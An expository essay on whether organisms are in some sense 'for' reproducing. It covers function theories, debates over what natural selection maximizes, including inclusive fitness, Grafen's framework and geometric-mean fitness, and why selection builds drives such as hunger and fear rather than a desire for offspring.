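# Reproduction as the purpose of organisms, and how an intelligent organism can misjudge it

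## What it means to say that organisms are for reproducing

Biologists often write as if living things had a purpose, most often reproduction. This appearance of purpose comes from natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in 1859. Traits that help their bearers leave descendants become common, so after enough generations organisms look as if they were designed to leave descendants. Humans have worked this out about themselves, and any sufficiently intelligent organism could in principle do the same. It might then take reproduction as its own purpose, or it might get the answer slightly wrong and settle on something that usually accompanies reproduction, such as staying alive or having many mates. Whether it has made a mistake depends on the sense, if any, in which organisms are for reproducing.

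### Natural selection and fitness

Selection occurs when the members of a population differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and the differences cause some individuals to leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). The make-up of the population then shifts without anyone having to intend it. If one individual in a thousand carries a variant, and carriers always pass it on and leave 10% more offspring on average than everybody else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Carriers reach half the population after about 73 generations. Chance, mutation and changing environments can all interrupt this spread, and many traits did not arise through selection, but intricate and useful structures such as eyes are hard to explain any other way.

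Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a gene variant, to later generations. If lightning kills one of two identical gazelles before it breeds, the survivor leaves more offspring, but both had the same fitness until the strike. In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, van Hateren (2017) therefore treats fitness as a propensity, meaning the organism's capacity and tendency to survive and reproduce. This propensity falls when food is scarce, recovers when conditions improve and reaches zero at death. The number of offspring an organism actually leaves reflects its fitness only statistically.

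Survival contributes to later generations only through reproduction, and the two can conflict sharply. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. A human onlooker would probably call this mating self-destructive. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, use the case to argue that only a comparison of offspring numbers can settle whether the behaviour is adaptive.

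A gene can also spread through the offspring of relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others will increase. It does so when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between recipient and helper, exceeds the cost to the helper:

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* and *c* are the expected offspring that the recipient gains and the helper loses, and *r* measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Selection therefore favors an act that loses the helper one offspring and gains the recipient three if they are full siblings (1.5 > 1), but not if they are first cousins (0.375 < 1). An organism's inclusive fitness is the sum of its effects on its own reproduction and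 on that of its relatives, with each effect weighted by relatedness. The claim that organisms are for reproducing has to include reproduction through relatives, or it would be false of a worker honeybee, which normally rears the queen's offspring and has none of its own.

### Why selection kept a behaviour, and what moves the animal

Worker honeybees occasionally lay eggs, and other workers eat them. A biologist may explain this by writing that the workers want the queen's offspring to survive instead. This is shorthand for an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason selection kept a behaviour. When a queen has mated with many males, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, so she raises her inclusive fitness by eating other workers' eggs. A proximate explanation gives the causes at work in the animal now, and both kinds of explanation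 can be true of the same behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses the bee to distinguish them. He argues that her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid to credit her with wanting anything, and that she acts on hormonal impulses.

The proximate mechanism behind a behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour suggests. Okasha describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that makes detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way, as if it had planned the route. Experiments show that the spider steers by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. In other animals, psychology probably does play a part. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive and watches whether the rat keeps pressing. If it does, it is acting from habit,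 but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food. Other researchers have argued that plovers that feign a broken wing really want to lead predators away from their young, and that jays that hide food out of sight of other birds act on beliefs and desires. The goals in these cases are food and the safety of chicks, not fitness.

So even when a behaviour has a goal, that goal can differ from its evolutionary function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down through the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. In Okasha's amended account of the biology, the plankton respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably persisted because of some other benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators. An experimenter could use a lamp to change the light without changing that benefit.

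### What a heart is for

"Function" in that example needs a definition, and philosophers have two main ones. The usual test case is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. *Function and Teleology* (Garson 2008) frames the problem as explaining why pumping is the heart's function and making the sound is not.

Wright answered in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they throb. This definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the person who would have mended it. The leak is still there because of what it does, but nobody would call that its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied the "because" to natural selection. On their selected-effects account, the function of a trait is the effect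 that explains why selection kept the trait. Ancestral hearts that pumped well helped their owners leave more descendants, who inherited such hearts, while the sound made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists room for malfunction among the standard requirements on a theory of function, and the selected-effects account can readily meet it. A heart with a hole in its septum may circulate too little blood to keep its owner alive, but pumping is still its function because selection kept hearts for their pumping.

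Robert Cummins objected in 1975 to philosophers who treated a statement about an organ's function as an explanation of why the organ exists. He thought such a statement helps to explain how a body does something. On his causal-role account, the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients, the chambers and valves contribute to the pumping, and their own parts can be analysed in the same way. The pistons in a car engine have functions in the same sense. The account leaves no room for malfunction, because a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping, and Cummins accepted this consequence. Functions also depend on which capacity the investigator chooses to explain. For somebody who studies how a chest produces the sounds a doctor hears, the heart's throbbing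 has a function, and the same method assigns functions to the parts of a process that ends in disease or death.

The selected-effects account has its own difficulties. William Harvey knew in 1616 what the heart does, more than two centuries before Darwin published, so he can hardly have been talking about selection. Millikan replied that "function" is a theoretical term of modern evolutionary biology and need not match what earlier speakers had in mind. A harder problem is that selection can keep a trait for different effects at different times. Feathers may have first spread because they helped in mating displays, later been useful for keeping warm, and later still persisted because they made good flight surfaces. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore ties function to the recent history of selection, though critics doubt that anyone can say how recent. Some philosophers, including Millikan and Godfrey-Smith,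 use the selected-effects account to explain why a trait exists and the causal-role account to explain how it works. The claim that organisms are for reproducing is about why organisms are as they are, so it has to rest on selected effects.

### From the parts to the whole animal

On either account, functions belong primarily to parts. An ovary is for producing eggs in the sense in which a heart is for pumping, but it does not follow that the animal is for anything. Both definitions are hard to extend to whole organisms. Cummins's account needs a larger system that contains the animal, and the animal's function then depends on which system is chosen. In a meadow, for example, an earthworm helps aerate the soil. The selected-effects account needs rival variants with different effects, some of which, like pumping, led to more reproduction. Reproduction is the measure of how well the variants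 did, so it is odd to count it also as one of the effects being measured. Wright's looser formula fits better, since there are rabbits because rabbits reproduce, but it also wrongly attributes a function to the leak in the hose.

Okasha connects the functions of traits to the goals of organisms in a different way. He observes that functions belong to traits, while goals can belong to whole organisms. One can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. A biologist may pass from traits with functions to an organism with a goal only if the traits show what he calls unity of purpose, which means that they evolved because each contributes to the same end, the organism's fitness or inclusive fitness. This is an empirical condition, and it sometimes fails. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome whose genes disrupt sperm production,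 so they produce no Y-bearing sperm and far fewer viable sperm altogether. The trait spread because it benefits that X chromosome, at the fly's expense. An ant that harbours the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it, as the fluke's life cycle requires. A biologist who assumed that everything this ant does furthers its own reproduction would misunderstand its behaviour. Okasha regards such cases as exceptions to a rule that mostly holds, because organisms have evolved mechanisms that suppress conflict among their genes. Where those mechanisms work, treating the animal as an agent pursuing fitness picks out a real pattern that a list of separate functions would miss.

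Okasha recommends talk of goals in evolutionary explanation as a heuristic, but he doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share some underlying nature. A tadpole turning into a frog and a salmon finding the stream where it hatched both reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but we can't learn how one process works by studying the other. Psychologists have also found that from an early age people see purposes where there are none, and Okasha suspects that biologists and philosophers do this too. If goal-directed processes do have something in common, he thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about.

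Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer another way to single out the whole organism. They ask whether an entity could maintain itself and multiply if it were moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most organisms could, as could a hive of honeybees, which beekeepers routinely move, but a human gene or kidney could not unless someone put it back in the right position. Organisms and some colonies are therefore candidates for having goals, and organs are poor ones. This test helps identify what could have a goal, but it cannot show that the goal is reproduction, because Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction from the start. They grant that it would be just as legitimate to give a cheetah the goal of catching its prey, on a shorter timescale.

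Some writers go further and treat agency as inherent in organisms. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) holds that there is no life without agency, and counts even basic life processes as a form of it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism is purposive through its own activity, and that goals make no sense without an agent who has them. DiFrisco and Gawne reject inherent agency as ["an empty concept without a research program"]. Their main argument is a dilemma. If an organism's goals as an agent are the same as the outcomes that selection favoured, then "agency" is another word for adaptation. If they are different, they require evidence beyond the behaviour itself, since any behaviour fits many possible goals. Multicellular organisms reliably tend towards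 death, and many living things reliably stay in contact with the ground, but biologists learn nothing by calling either a goal. DiFrisco and Gawne therefore accept only two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which selection explains, and the goals that some animals with complex nervous systems represent in their minds. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that they have chosen a broad target, though he agrees that anyone who denies that mechanisms or selection can explain agency should face a high threshold of proof.

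DiFrisco and Gawne object to talk of agency that is not marked as metaphor. This objection applies less to Okasha, whose work they list among the openly metaphorical uses. The two sides largely agree that selection shaped the working parts of organisms through their effects on fitness, and that in most organisms most of those effects serve the same end. In that sense organisms are for reproducing, though nobody gave them this purpose and they need not represent it. DiFrisco and Gawne add that human beings, who do represent goals, can set themselves new ones with no direct relation to fitness, such as the goals of a sport.

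### The argument in four steps

An organism that can represent goals may also be able to represent facts about where it came from, and it can then form a view, true or false, of what it is for. The argument that such an organism can misjudge its purpose, and live by the misjudgement, has four steps:

1. **Selection has an implicit utility function.** There is a quantity that selection acts as if it were maximizing, although nothing in nature represents it as a goal. Inclusive fitness is the usual candidate, and biologists dispute whether selection strictly maximizes anything.
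2. **The function is simple enough to infer.** From its own body and behaviour, and from those of other species, an intelligent organism could conclude that selection shaped it to leave descendants. What it concludes is its inferred purpose.
3. **The inference can miss.** Survival, mating and the number of one's children all tend to go along with fitness, so the evidence may fit more than one answer. The organism may settle on a proxy goal, which goes along with the implicit utility function in some conditions and parts from it in others. An *Antechinus* clever enough to ask the question, and content with the answer "staying alive", would have made this mistake.
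4. **A missed inference can become a goal.** The organism may come to want its inferred purpose for its own sake, and pursue it even where doing so lowers its fitness. This takes more than knowledge, and whether a biological purpose gives anyone a reason to act is a separate question.

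## What natural selection maximizes, if it maximizes anything

If selection has an implicit utility function, it should be possible to name it. Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, tries to do so by imagining that a divine engineer made every living thing and asking what the engineer wanted to maximize. He borrows two ideas. The first is reverse engineering, which means assuming that an unfamiliar object was designed for a purpose and working out which purpose its design would serve well. A future archaeologist who dug up a slide rule could infer that it was for multiplying and dividing, since that would explain its precise scales, which are unlikely to be an accident. It could also butter bread, but a butter knife needs no sliding part. The second idea is the utility function, which in economics is the quantity that somebody maximizes. An observer could study a government's conduct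 and conclude that it maximizes employment, or the wealth of the ruling family.

If one engineer designed both cheetahs and gazelles, the cheetah's teeth, claws, eyes and leg muscles suggest that he wanted dead gazelles, while the gazelle's body suggests that he wanted live gazelles and starving cheetahs. Dawkins considers a God who enjoys blood sports and one who worries about overpopulation, then answers that both animals maximize "DNA survival". DNA survives in cheetahs by making them good at killing gazelles, and in gazelles by making them good at escaping. The same answer explains behaviour that serves neither the animal nor its species. For example, one student of wrens claimed that a male sang itself to death. Genes that make males attractive to females are passed on even if they put some of those males at risk.

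It also explains why bodies wear out. Dawkins retells a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly learned from a survey of scrapyards that one part of the Model T, the kingpin, never failed, and ordered worse kingpins. Similarly, if one bone in a gibbon's body never broke, selection would favour gibbons that put less calcium into it and more into other bones or milk. Nor does selection favour spending resources on vigour in old age, because it does little for reproduction.

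In Dawkins's most careful wording, the maximized quantity is "the survival of the DNA responsible for the feature you are trying to explain". This quantity is different for each stretch of DNA, and selection does not increase a combined total of cheetah and gazelle DNA. The definition does not specify how to measure survival, for example by copies in the next generation or in the thousandth. It also leaves open whether a whole animal, as opposed to its genes, acts as if it were maximizing anything.

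### Average fitness can fall

Biologists who study animal behaviour routinely assume that selection maximizes some measure of fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguishes several versions of this claim. One is that selection raises the average fitness of a population. Another is that evolution reaches equilibrium when each organism has the traits that give it the highest fitness available to it.

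In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that average fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seemed to guarantee that average fitness could not fall. But in 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which it does fall. George Price argued in 1972 that the theorem covers only the change that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. Those effects often depend on how common other genes are, which selection alters. Birch concludes that the theorem is true but does not give the direction in which selection pushes a population.

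Dawkins's example of forest trees shows how this can happen without genetic complications. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees produces 100 seeds. Growing a tall trunk uses resources that would have made 30 seeds, but the first tall tree gains enough extra light to make 50 more, so it produces 120. Once every tree is tall, no tree gains extra light and each produces 70, while a short tree in their shade produces 40. Tall trees produce more seeds than short ones in either forest, so they take over, and average output falls from 100 to 70. This is called frequency dependence because the value of a trait depends on how many others have it.

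Each tall tree still does as well as it can, given what its neighbours do. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. It gives defenders of maximization a reason to make their claim about individual fitness rather than the population's average fitness.

### Grafen's optimizing individual

The biologist Alan Grafen set out to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing their fitness. His project, Formal Darwinism, connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is an equation of Price's for the change in a gene's frequency over one generation. In its simplest form it is:

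Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*

Here *p* is the gene's frequency within an individual, *w* is the number of offspring the individual leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive when carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers. For example, suppose a population has four asexual animals, two carriers with three offspring each and two non-carriers with one each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the gene's frequency should rise by 0.5/2, or 0.25. This matches the actual rise from two animals in four to six in eight.

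The second piece is an optimization programme of the kind economists use to model choice. It has a set of feasible phenotypes (bodies and behaviours an organism could have) and a maximand, the quantity to be maximized. Grafen's maximand is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

He then proves links between the two. Every individual has the best feasible phenotype if and only if no heritable difference covaries with fitness and no feasible alternative would spread. If all individuals fall equally short of that phenotype, selection does not change gene frequencies, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. If they fall short by different amounts, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the maximand. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same challenges, and that fitness does not depend on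 what others do. Grafen extended the links to social behaviour in 2006 by making inclusive fitness the maximand, but still assumed that fitness does not depend on frequency.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show what biologists want, which is that evolution comes to rest at the best phenotype. His main counterexample is the gene variant behind sickle-cell anaemia. One copy protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. If people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.2, the population settles where one gene copy in nine is the sickle variant. Average fitness is then as high as these genes allow, but only about 20% of people have the best phenotype, while 79% are vulnerable to malaria and just over 1% have anaemia.

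The opposite can happen too. If every individual started with one copy, all would be optimal, and Grafen's conditions for having nothing to select would hold. But random mating would give a quarter of the next generation two copies and another quarter none. Grafen has pointed out such cases.

Selection may also never reach a stable state. Some strains of bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, some make only the antidote, and some make neither. The toxin-maker kills the undefended strain. The antidote-only strain outgrows the toxin-maker because it spends no resources on the toxin, and the undefended strain outgrows the antidote-only strain because it spends none on either. Each step replaces a strain with one that does better against it, and after three steps the first strain is back. Grafen's links hold throughout such a cycle, so, as Birch observes, they give no reason to expect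 improvements to accumulate.

Peter Hammerstein offers a partial answer by comparing evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before a final stop where organisms have their best traits. A mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move the sickle-cell population on from its temporary stop. Whether such a mutation appears before the environment changes is an empirical question that can't be settled within Grafen's framework, because the framework doesn't include mutation. Birch suggests reasoning backwards from the traits that do come close to the best available. The special conditions for maximizing fitness probably held in the history of those traits, and biologists can look for evidence that they did.

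### When animals act as if maximizing inclusive fitness

Hamilton's rule allows for relatives, but in its simple form it also assumes that the effects of social behaviour add up. Let two half-siblings, related by one quarter, each have the chance to help the other. Helping costs the helper 1 offspring and gives the other 3. Since 0.25 × 3 is less than 1, selection opposes it. Now suppose that when both help, each gains a further *d* = 0.8, as two hunters may catch more than twice as much as one. If *p* is the frequency of the helping gene, a helper's sibling also helps with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and the gene spreads when:

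*rb* + *d*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] > *c*

When the gene is very rare, the left side is about 0.95 and the gene dies out. If half the population carries it, the left side is 1.25 and the gene spreads, even though the act, the cost and the relatedness are the same. It is also unclear how much of the extra 0.8 counts toward each sibling's inclusive fitness, which includes only the effects that an individual causes.

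Some theorists respond by dropping inclusive fitness and counting an individual's own expected offspring, including those it has because others helped. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, agree that this count predicts gene frequencies in more models than inclusive fitness does, including a two-player game analysed by Okasha and Johannes Martens. But they object that an animal cannot adjust the count, because the count depends partly on its partners' genes. An animal can only adjust its own effects on itself and others, so a theory of how selection designs animals needs a quantity built from those effects. They concede that nobody has defined inclusive fitness satisfactorily for every possible model, and defend it as an approximation that lets biologists make predictions from relatedness and fitness effects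 without knowing the genetics.

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, looked for a goal that individuals would appear to pursue in a population living in many small patches. At the level of genes, they take the maximized quantity to be invasion fitness, the rate at which a rare variant multiplies when everyone else has the usual trait. They found no simple goal for individuals that matches invasion fitness in general. But when selection is weak, meaning that the variants differ only slightly in their effects on fitness, individuals behave as if they cared about a weighted mixture of their own payoff, the payoff their group would get if everybody acted as they do, and their advantage over their neighbours.

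Population structure affects an animal's apparent goal through the relatedness of neighbours. In one version of the model, each patch has *N* adults, one adult per patch dies at a time, and a fraction *m* of offspring move away. The relatedness between neighbours is then (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m* + *Nm*). With ten adults per patch, this is 0.47 if a tenth of offspring move away and 0.09 if half do. Animals whose ancestors moved away at such different rates can therefore have quite different apparent goals.

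*When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2020) gives the most general result of this kind, allowing for different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. In an uninvadable population, where every feasible mutant dies out, a version of inclusive fitness is at its maximum however strong selection is. This fitness belongs to the average carrier of a gene in a given class. It cannot in general belong to a single animal, because the chance that an animal's neighbours carry the same gene depends on how that gene affected survival and reproduction in earlier generations. When selection is weak, this influence is small enough to ignore, and each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, provided that the others do too.

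Lehmann and Rousset accept an approximation, noting that engineers landed people on the moon with Newtonian mechanics. Their result also affects how to interpret field studies. In an uninvadable population, any mutant form of helping has a cost at least as great as its weighted benefit, so a researcher who finds that *rb* − *c* is roughly zero may be looking at a population near equilibrium. The finding would not show that relatedness is unimportant.

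### Conflict between genes in one body

Grafen's proofs also assume fair meiosis, in which each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg. The X chromosome that disrupts sperm production in some fruit flies breaks this rule. Suppose a gene gets into 90% of a carrier's sperm or eggs instead of 50%, but reduces the carrier's fertility by a fifth. While the gene is rare, it leaves 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.44 copies for every copy that an ordinary gene leaves, so it becomes more common even though its carriers have fewer offspring.

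Biased transmission is the best outcome for this gene, but a gene on another chromosome does best if a mutation restores normal transmission and fertility. No single measure of the carrier's inclusive fitness gives the right answer for both genes. Dawkins's formula covers both cases because it refers to the DNA responsible for the feature in question, but it then gives the carrier two utility functions.

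Levin and Grafen reply, much as Okasha does, that the rest of the genome (the "parliament of the genes") usually suppresses genes that benefit themselves at its expense. On this view, an organism's inclusive fitness represents what benefits the majority of its genes. This approximation is good enough for most traits of most animals, but its accuracy depends on how well suppression has worked in the species being studied.

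### Good years and bad years

Natural selection does not always maximize the average number of offspring, even when there are no rivals within the same body and no social behaviour. For example, two types of animal might each live one year, breed once and die. Good and bad years are equally likely, and all members of a type have a good or bad year together.

| | Offspring in a good year | Offspring in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 animals after ten good and ten bad years |
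|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.89 | about 107 |
| Type B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 | about 57,700 |

An animal of type A has more offspring on average than one of type B, but type A's population shrinks while type B's grows. Yearly growth factors multiply, so one good year and one bad year together multiply type A's population by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and type B's by 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. The square root of each product is the geometric mean, which gives the typical growth factor per year.

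The arithmetic mean still gives the correct expected size. Over twenty years, type A's expected size is 2.1 to the twentieth power, or nearly 2.8 million times its starting size. More than a million of that comes from a single history, twenty good years in a row, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening. In nearly all the other histories, type A ends up far smaller than expected. To finish ahead of type B, it needs at least 13 good years out of 20, which happens about 13% of the time. Over a century it needs at least 63 good years, and the chance falls below 1%.

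The result depends on all animals of a type having good and bad years together. If each animal's luck were independent, about half of a large population would do well every year. Type A would then grow by a factor of 2.1 a year and far outgrow type B.

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, build a general model on this difference. Each individual in it lives for one period and chooses between two actions. It takes the first with an inherited probability *f* and the second otherwise, leaves *x*₁ or *x*₂ offspring accordingly, and dies. When everyone who takes the same action has the same luck, the type that comes to dominate is the one whose *f* maximizes the expected logarithm of its average number of offspring:

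E[log(*f x*₁ + (1 − *f*)*x*₂)]

Maximizing this is the same as maximizing the geometric mean. When each individual's luck is independent of the others', selection favors the type with the highest expected number of offspring.

In a shared environment the best *f* can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the two actions are the ways of life of types A and B. The best type then follows A's with probability 0.325 and B's otherwise. Its numbers change by a factor of about 2.31 in good years and 0.74 in bad ones, so it grows by about 31% a year, faster than either pure type. Members with the same genes may behave differently, and those that happen to follow B's way of life have fewer expected offspring than they could have had. Nothing is wrong with them as products of selection, because selection has favoured the probability that they share, which one can recognize only by looking at the type as a whole.

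In a special case, the model yields probability matching, which psychologists have observed in people and other animals. Suppose three years in four are dry. Nesting on low ground leaves three offspring in a dry year and none in a wet one, and nesting on high ground does the reverse. An animal maximizing its own expected offspring would always nest low, but a type that always did so would die out in the first wet year. The type that grows fastest nests low with probability three quarters, which matches the probability of a dry year.

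Grafen measures offspring relative to the population average, but this does not remove the difficulty. In a population almost entirely of type B, a rare animal of type A leaves 2.67 times the average number of offspring in a good year and 0.2 times in a bad one, or 1.43 times on average. Type A's expected share of the next generation therefore rises, even though its share almost certainly dwindles over many generations. A measure that correctly predicts the next generation can thus fail to predict which type will survive in the long run.

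### Is fitness a target at all?

So far the disagreement has been about which measure of fitness selection maximizes. Kaj Sotala argued in a 2023 essay, written for a debate about whether evolution is a good analogy for training AI systems, that fitness is the wrong sort of thing to be maximized. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits are the targets of selection. If so, selection has no constant target, because it favours different traits in different conditions. It favours long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm, and it can favour bacteria that make a toxin at one time and those that don't at another.

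The theoretical biology paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word "fitness".

Defenders of the shorthand reply that the changes in fur are not arbitrary. One could say that selection favoured a single rule all along, "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is warm", and extend it to every environment the species meets. The full rule would amount to a description of what raises fitness in each environment. Defenders also appeal to the direction of causes. A breeder who wants dark moths can pick the colour first and then arrange for dark moths to have more offspring. When birds eat the moths that stand out against dark bark, nobody has picked a colour. Dark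 moths become common because they survive and breed, and if the bark turns pale, the same process makes them rare. Fitness explains this reversal, which a list of favoured colours would only record.

This reply seems right as an explanation, but part of Sotala's point still holds. Selection acts on fitness only through particular traits in particular surroundings, so a species that spent its whole history in the cold may have long fur and be unable to grow short fur. "Fitness as the objective" is a fair summary of why traits spread, but a poor guide to what traits an animal will have when its surroundings change.

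### Persistence, and the version of reproduction that survives

Reproduction may itself be only a means to persistence. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, holds that the implicit utility function of any evolutionary process reduces to persistence through time. He means the persistence of a type of organism, which he equates with the species, not of the individual. He calls this goal "almost tautological", since replicators that succeed go on replicating and the rest go extinct.

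Persistence covers all the cases above. Type A fails because it does not last, however many offspring its members can expect. But the species is the wrong unit. The wren's singing and the height of forest trees spread through competition within a species, and Dawkins uses both to show that the good of the species is not what selection increases. Persistence also does not rank types that would all last if left alone. Type B grows by 22% a year and would persist indefinitely by itself. But if it starts in equal numbers with the mixed type, which grows by 31%, in a habitat with a fixed number of places, the mixed type outnumbers it by about 700 to one after a typical century, and type B eventually disappears because it multiplies more slowly.

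Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also treat persistence, meaning survival long enough to replicate, as the ultimate goal of living things. They argue that organisms satisfy this goal rather than maximize it. In their view, an organism is either viable or not, and there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. They are right that selection gives no common score to organisms in different niches. But when variants compete for the same places, being viable is not enough, and Hamidi and Deacon themselves count optimizing fitness within a niche as one of two engines of adaptation.

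Despite these objections, it still holds that selection favours the heritable variant whose copies multiply fastest over the long run, compared with its rivals, in the conditions it meets and given what the organisms around it do. Even then, the population may never reach a stable state, as the bacteria show. For a whole organism, the nearest equivalent is inclusive fitness, measured over many generations when organisms share the same good and bad luck. It is a close approximation when selection is weak, the population is near equilibrium and the organism's genes mostly benefit from the same things.

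Maximizing the expected number of offspring is a different goal. An organism that took this as its purpose, and lived where the good and bad years above were equally common, would always choose type A's way of life. If its descendants did the same, their numbers would typically shrink by about a tenth a year.

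## Why selection builds drives instead of a desire to reproduce

Suppose an animal had the right measure of fitness in mind and wanted nothing else. It would eat, mate, sleep or run from a predator only if it believed that doing so would add to its descendants. It would do badly, because it could seldom tell which acts would have that effect. Real animals instead have built-in drives, which are motives such as hunger, lust and fear that selection produced because acting on them used to raise fitness. An animal can act on these drives without knowing why it has them.

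### Why an organism cannot observe its own fitness

The anthropologist Donald Symons and two founders of evolutionary psychology, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, argued that no organism could use fitness as a guide to action. An act's effect on fitness depends on how acts of that kind, in similar surroundings, affect the number of descendants, and this pattern appears only over many lives. A mother choosing between two roots to feed her daughter can taste straight away which is sweeter, but she will not live to count all the descendants. Even if she did, she could not see how many there would have been with the other root.

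The difficulty remains even if the organism has only to count its own offspring. Suppose a food raises the average number of surviving offspring from 2.0 to 2.2, while the number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 1.5. To detect the difference, a researcher would compare a group that eats the food with a group that does not. By the usual convention she would accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and would want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of lives she needs in each group is:

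*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.2² ≈ 880

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. An organism lives only once, but even if it could live once with the food and once without, and compare the results, it would pick the better diet only about 54% of the time.

Yet 10% more offspring is a large evolutionary advantage, and a gene variant that gave its carriers a taste for the food could spread quickly. Selection acts on differences in offspring across the whole population, and later generations inherit the result as a taste.

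Mating raises the same problem. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. At that rate, 34 encounters have about an even chance of producing no child. The probability also varies with the partner's age and health. Mutation and selection can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but they are much less likely to produce an animal that knows these probabilities. Van Hateren has proposed that organisms carry an internal estimate of their own fitness, but that estimate would also have to draw on things the organism can sense now.

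### Why the reward is for food

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) wants something done and has to rely on another (the agent) who knows things the principal does not, as shareholders rely on a company's manager. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) treats natural selection as the principal and the individual organism as the agent. Unlike an employer, who can offer a manager a bonus but cannot choose what the manager enjoys, natural selection can shape what the organism enjoys.

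Fixed behaviour would be simpler, and many animals have a good deal of it, but no inherited instruction can specify where this year's food will be. An animal that might meet any two of 100 foods would also need 4,950 instructions to cover every pair, whereas 100 values, one for each food, would settle all the choices. Robson makes this point in passing. He mainly argues that an animal with a utility function, a scale of how rewarding it finds things, can respond well to situations that none of its ancestors met.

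Robson then asks why the scale should measure food rather than offspring. His model is a two-armed bandit, in which an animal chooses repeatedly between two sources of food with unknown payoffs, like a pair of slot machines. Each choice gives it some amount of food, and each amount produces some average number of offspring. The animal could judge a source by the offspring it had while feeding there, but it has so few offspring that it would often judge wrongly. It does better to judge by what it ate, if it finds each meal rewarding in proportion to the number of offspring such a meal produces on average. No single animal could have discovered those averages. As Robson puts it, the utility function substitutes the experience of many individuals for that of one.

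Suppose one feeding ground yields an average of 11 berries a day and another yields 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The test that needed 880 lives per group now needs about 140 days at each ground, which is feasible for an animal that lives several years. Animals do seem to learn this way. John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits a choice between two sources of food without showing them which was better. The birds gave up some food early to find out, and still got within 5% of the most food any strategy could have obtained.

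Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) shows formally that a simple rule of thumb that uses these rewards leads to the evolutionary optimum without needing beliefs about probabilities. It also shows that any rule that reaches the optimum whatever the unknown payoffs are must behave as if it used exactly these rewards.

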